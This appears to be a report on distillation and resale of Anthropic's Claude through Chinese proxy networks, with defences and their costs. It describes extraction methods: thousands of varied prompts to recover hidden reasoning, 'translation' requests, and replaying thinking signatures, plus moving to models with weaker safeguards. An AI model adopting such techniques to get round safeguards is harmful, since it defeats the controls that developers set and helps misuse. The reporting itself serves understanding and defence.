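Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Many people in China use proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that open accounts elsewhere and pass requests along to Claude. They create thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

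Most people who buy from a transfer station may just want to use Claude, but the lab can't tell who they are. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Someone used Claude through that account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The operators of more than 20 deceptive dating apps also relied on Chinese resellers. They used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while telling users they were talking to people.

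Resellers often save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts for its training data, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect training data.

Martindale notes that transcript sales are especially hard to stop. The conversations come from real users asking ordinary questions, so they lack the repetitive patterns that exposed DeepSeek. The company that trains on them may never have an account with the lab.

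### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated in its S-1 that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its rules. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the 5% to 7% estimate covers customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking either its usage policies or its commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that the company counted revenue it recorded before limiting or ending these customers' access. The estimate therefore leaves out violators Anthropic has not found, and it could rise as monitoring improves. It is also not a forecast of lost sales, because some of these customers may return through new accounts.

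Anthropic does not divide the figure by type of violation or, as Cape Fear Advisors note, by quarter. Distillation probably accounts for only a small part of it, with most of the money coming from other violations, such as resale to people in barred countries. The campaigns in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges. At $1 each, which is a high price for most requests, they would have brought in $190 million, about a tenth of the low estimate. The table doesn't cover all nine months, but the gap is probably too large for the missing months to explain.

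Either way, stricter enforcement will cost Anthropic some revenue. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September, expects a smaller share of its revenue to come from violators, and warned investors that its growth could suffer. A lab that needs revenue to pay for its computing has a reason to enforce its rules slowly, but it could lose more in the long run by letting competitors copy its model.

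### Defences and their cost to honest customers

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from a barred country, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on its programmes for education, security research and startups, because fraudsters used these most often to open accounts. Honest applicants must provide more personal data and may wait longer. Students and new companies will usually find it harder to prove their identity than large businesses will.

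Rate limits do little against a company with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 850 each, which a programmer with a busy coding agent could plausibly send. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, and no useful service could set a limit that low.

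Labs therefore also use classifiers, programs that look for suspicious patterns across requests and accounts. Because honest accounts greatly outnumber fraudulent ones, even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 0.5% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones. If the lab banned them all, more than two-thirds of the banned accounts would be honest. Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts only when it is confident, which protects honest users but lets more fraud through.

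#### Hiding the model's reasoning

Before Claude answers a hard question, it writes out its reasoning. This is valuable training data for anyone trying to copy the model because it shows how to reach the answer. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of the reasoning instead, which makes it harder for developers to find out why an answer was wrong.

The companies looked for ways around this. One tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

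Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant for long conversations. The API returns a reference to Claude's reasoning, called a thinking signature, instead of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the signature back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the signatures back into the full reasoning.

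With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a partial fix it calls preserved thinking. New API accounts cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This also restricts honest developers, who may want to shorten a long history or add a tool halfway through.

#### Altered replies and watermarks

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs subtly change their replies to suspected distillers so that the replies are less useful for training. A distiller might take a while to notice this, whereas it would notice a ban at once and open new accounts. But if the classifier wrongly flags an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing why, so a lab that did this would risk losing its customers' trust. The agencies also note that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

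A lab could instead watermark its text by slightly favouring certain tokens in a secret pattern. If a competitor trained on enough of this text, its model might show the same pattern, which would be evidence of copying. A watermark would not prevent copying, and the competitor could weaken it by rewriting the replies. Strong watermarks may also make the text slightly worse for everyone. Anthropic does not list watermarks among its published defences.

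#### Sharing information

When a distillation campaign targets several labs, each lab sees only part of it. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and the White House plans to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. If one lab wrongly suspected an honest customer, several others could ban that customer too. Sharing prompts would also expose more of customers' private data than sharing IP addresses or payment details.

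Zhipu's behaviour shows why labs need to cooperate. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker, and Zhipu got much of what it wanted.

These defences have made distillation harder but have not stopped it. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million in September. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but when Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool, which suggests that the problem is real.

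### When a cloud company holds the account

Detecting abuse is harder when a lab sells access through other companies' clouds. The proxy networks that Anthropic found had spread their requests across its API and third-party clouds, so each company may see only a modest amount of traffic. The next table is inferred from who runs each service and who bills the customer. Contracts may give a company further rights that are not public.

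| Route | Who knows the customer | Who can check the prompts | Who can block one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic or AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Mainly AWS | AWS |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| A reseller or routing service | The reseller | The reseller and whoever runs the model | The reseller |

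On Bedrock, Anthropic depends on Amazon to detect and stop distillation campaigns. Amazon knows who pays and can see whether an account suddenly starts many machines or uses a stolen card. But it may not recognise a technique that Anthropic has just discovered on its own API, unless Anthropic shares the details. On Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can recognise the prompts, but may need the cloud company's help to find out that several accounts belong to one customer.

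The lab can act directly against a reseller only by closing its entire account, which also cuts off the reseller's honest customers. According to the US agencies, routing services that combine many users' requests automatically remove information about individual users. Some of these services are popular with developers in the United States and Europe, so labs can't simply ban them all.

Cloud companies also have less incentive than labs to stop abuse. A cloud company earns money from an abusive customer until someone closes the account, while the lab bears most of the harm if a competitor copies its model. Amazon has more reason than most hosts to prevent copying, because it owns a large stake in Anthropic.

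Privacy promises make detection even harder. Anthropic reports that state-linked researchers evaded its controls partly by abusing zero-retention accounts, whose prompts it doesn't keep. Such abuse is the main argument for the 30-day rule that drove some customers away from Fable 5. Under the milder rule that later applied on Bedrock, AWS does the investigating.

A lab can withdraw a model from everyone much more easily than it can identify one customer. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings, reports that the order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable was on sale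 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own API. Both models went offline worldwide within hours and stayed offline for 19 days. Anthropic probably had to cut off Americans as well because neither it nor the cloud companies could tell the nationality of everyone using a business account.
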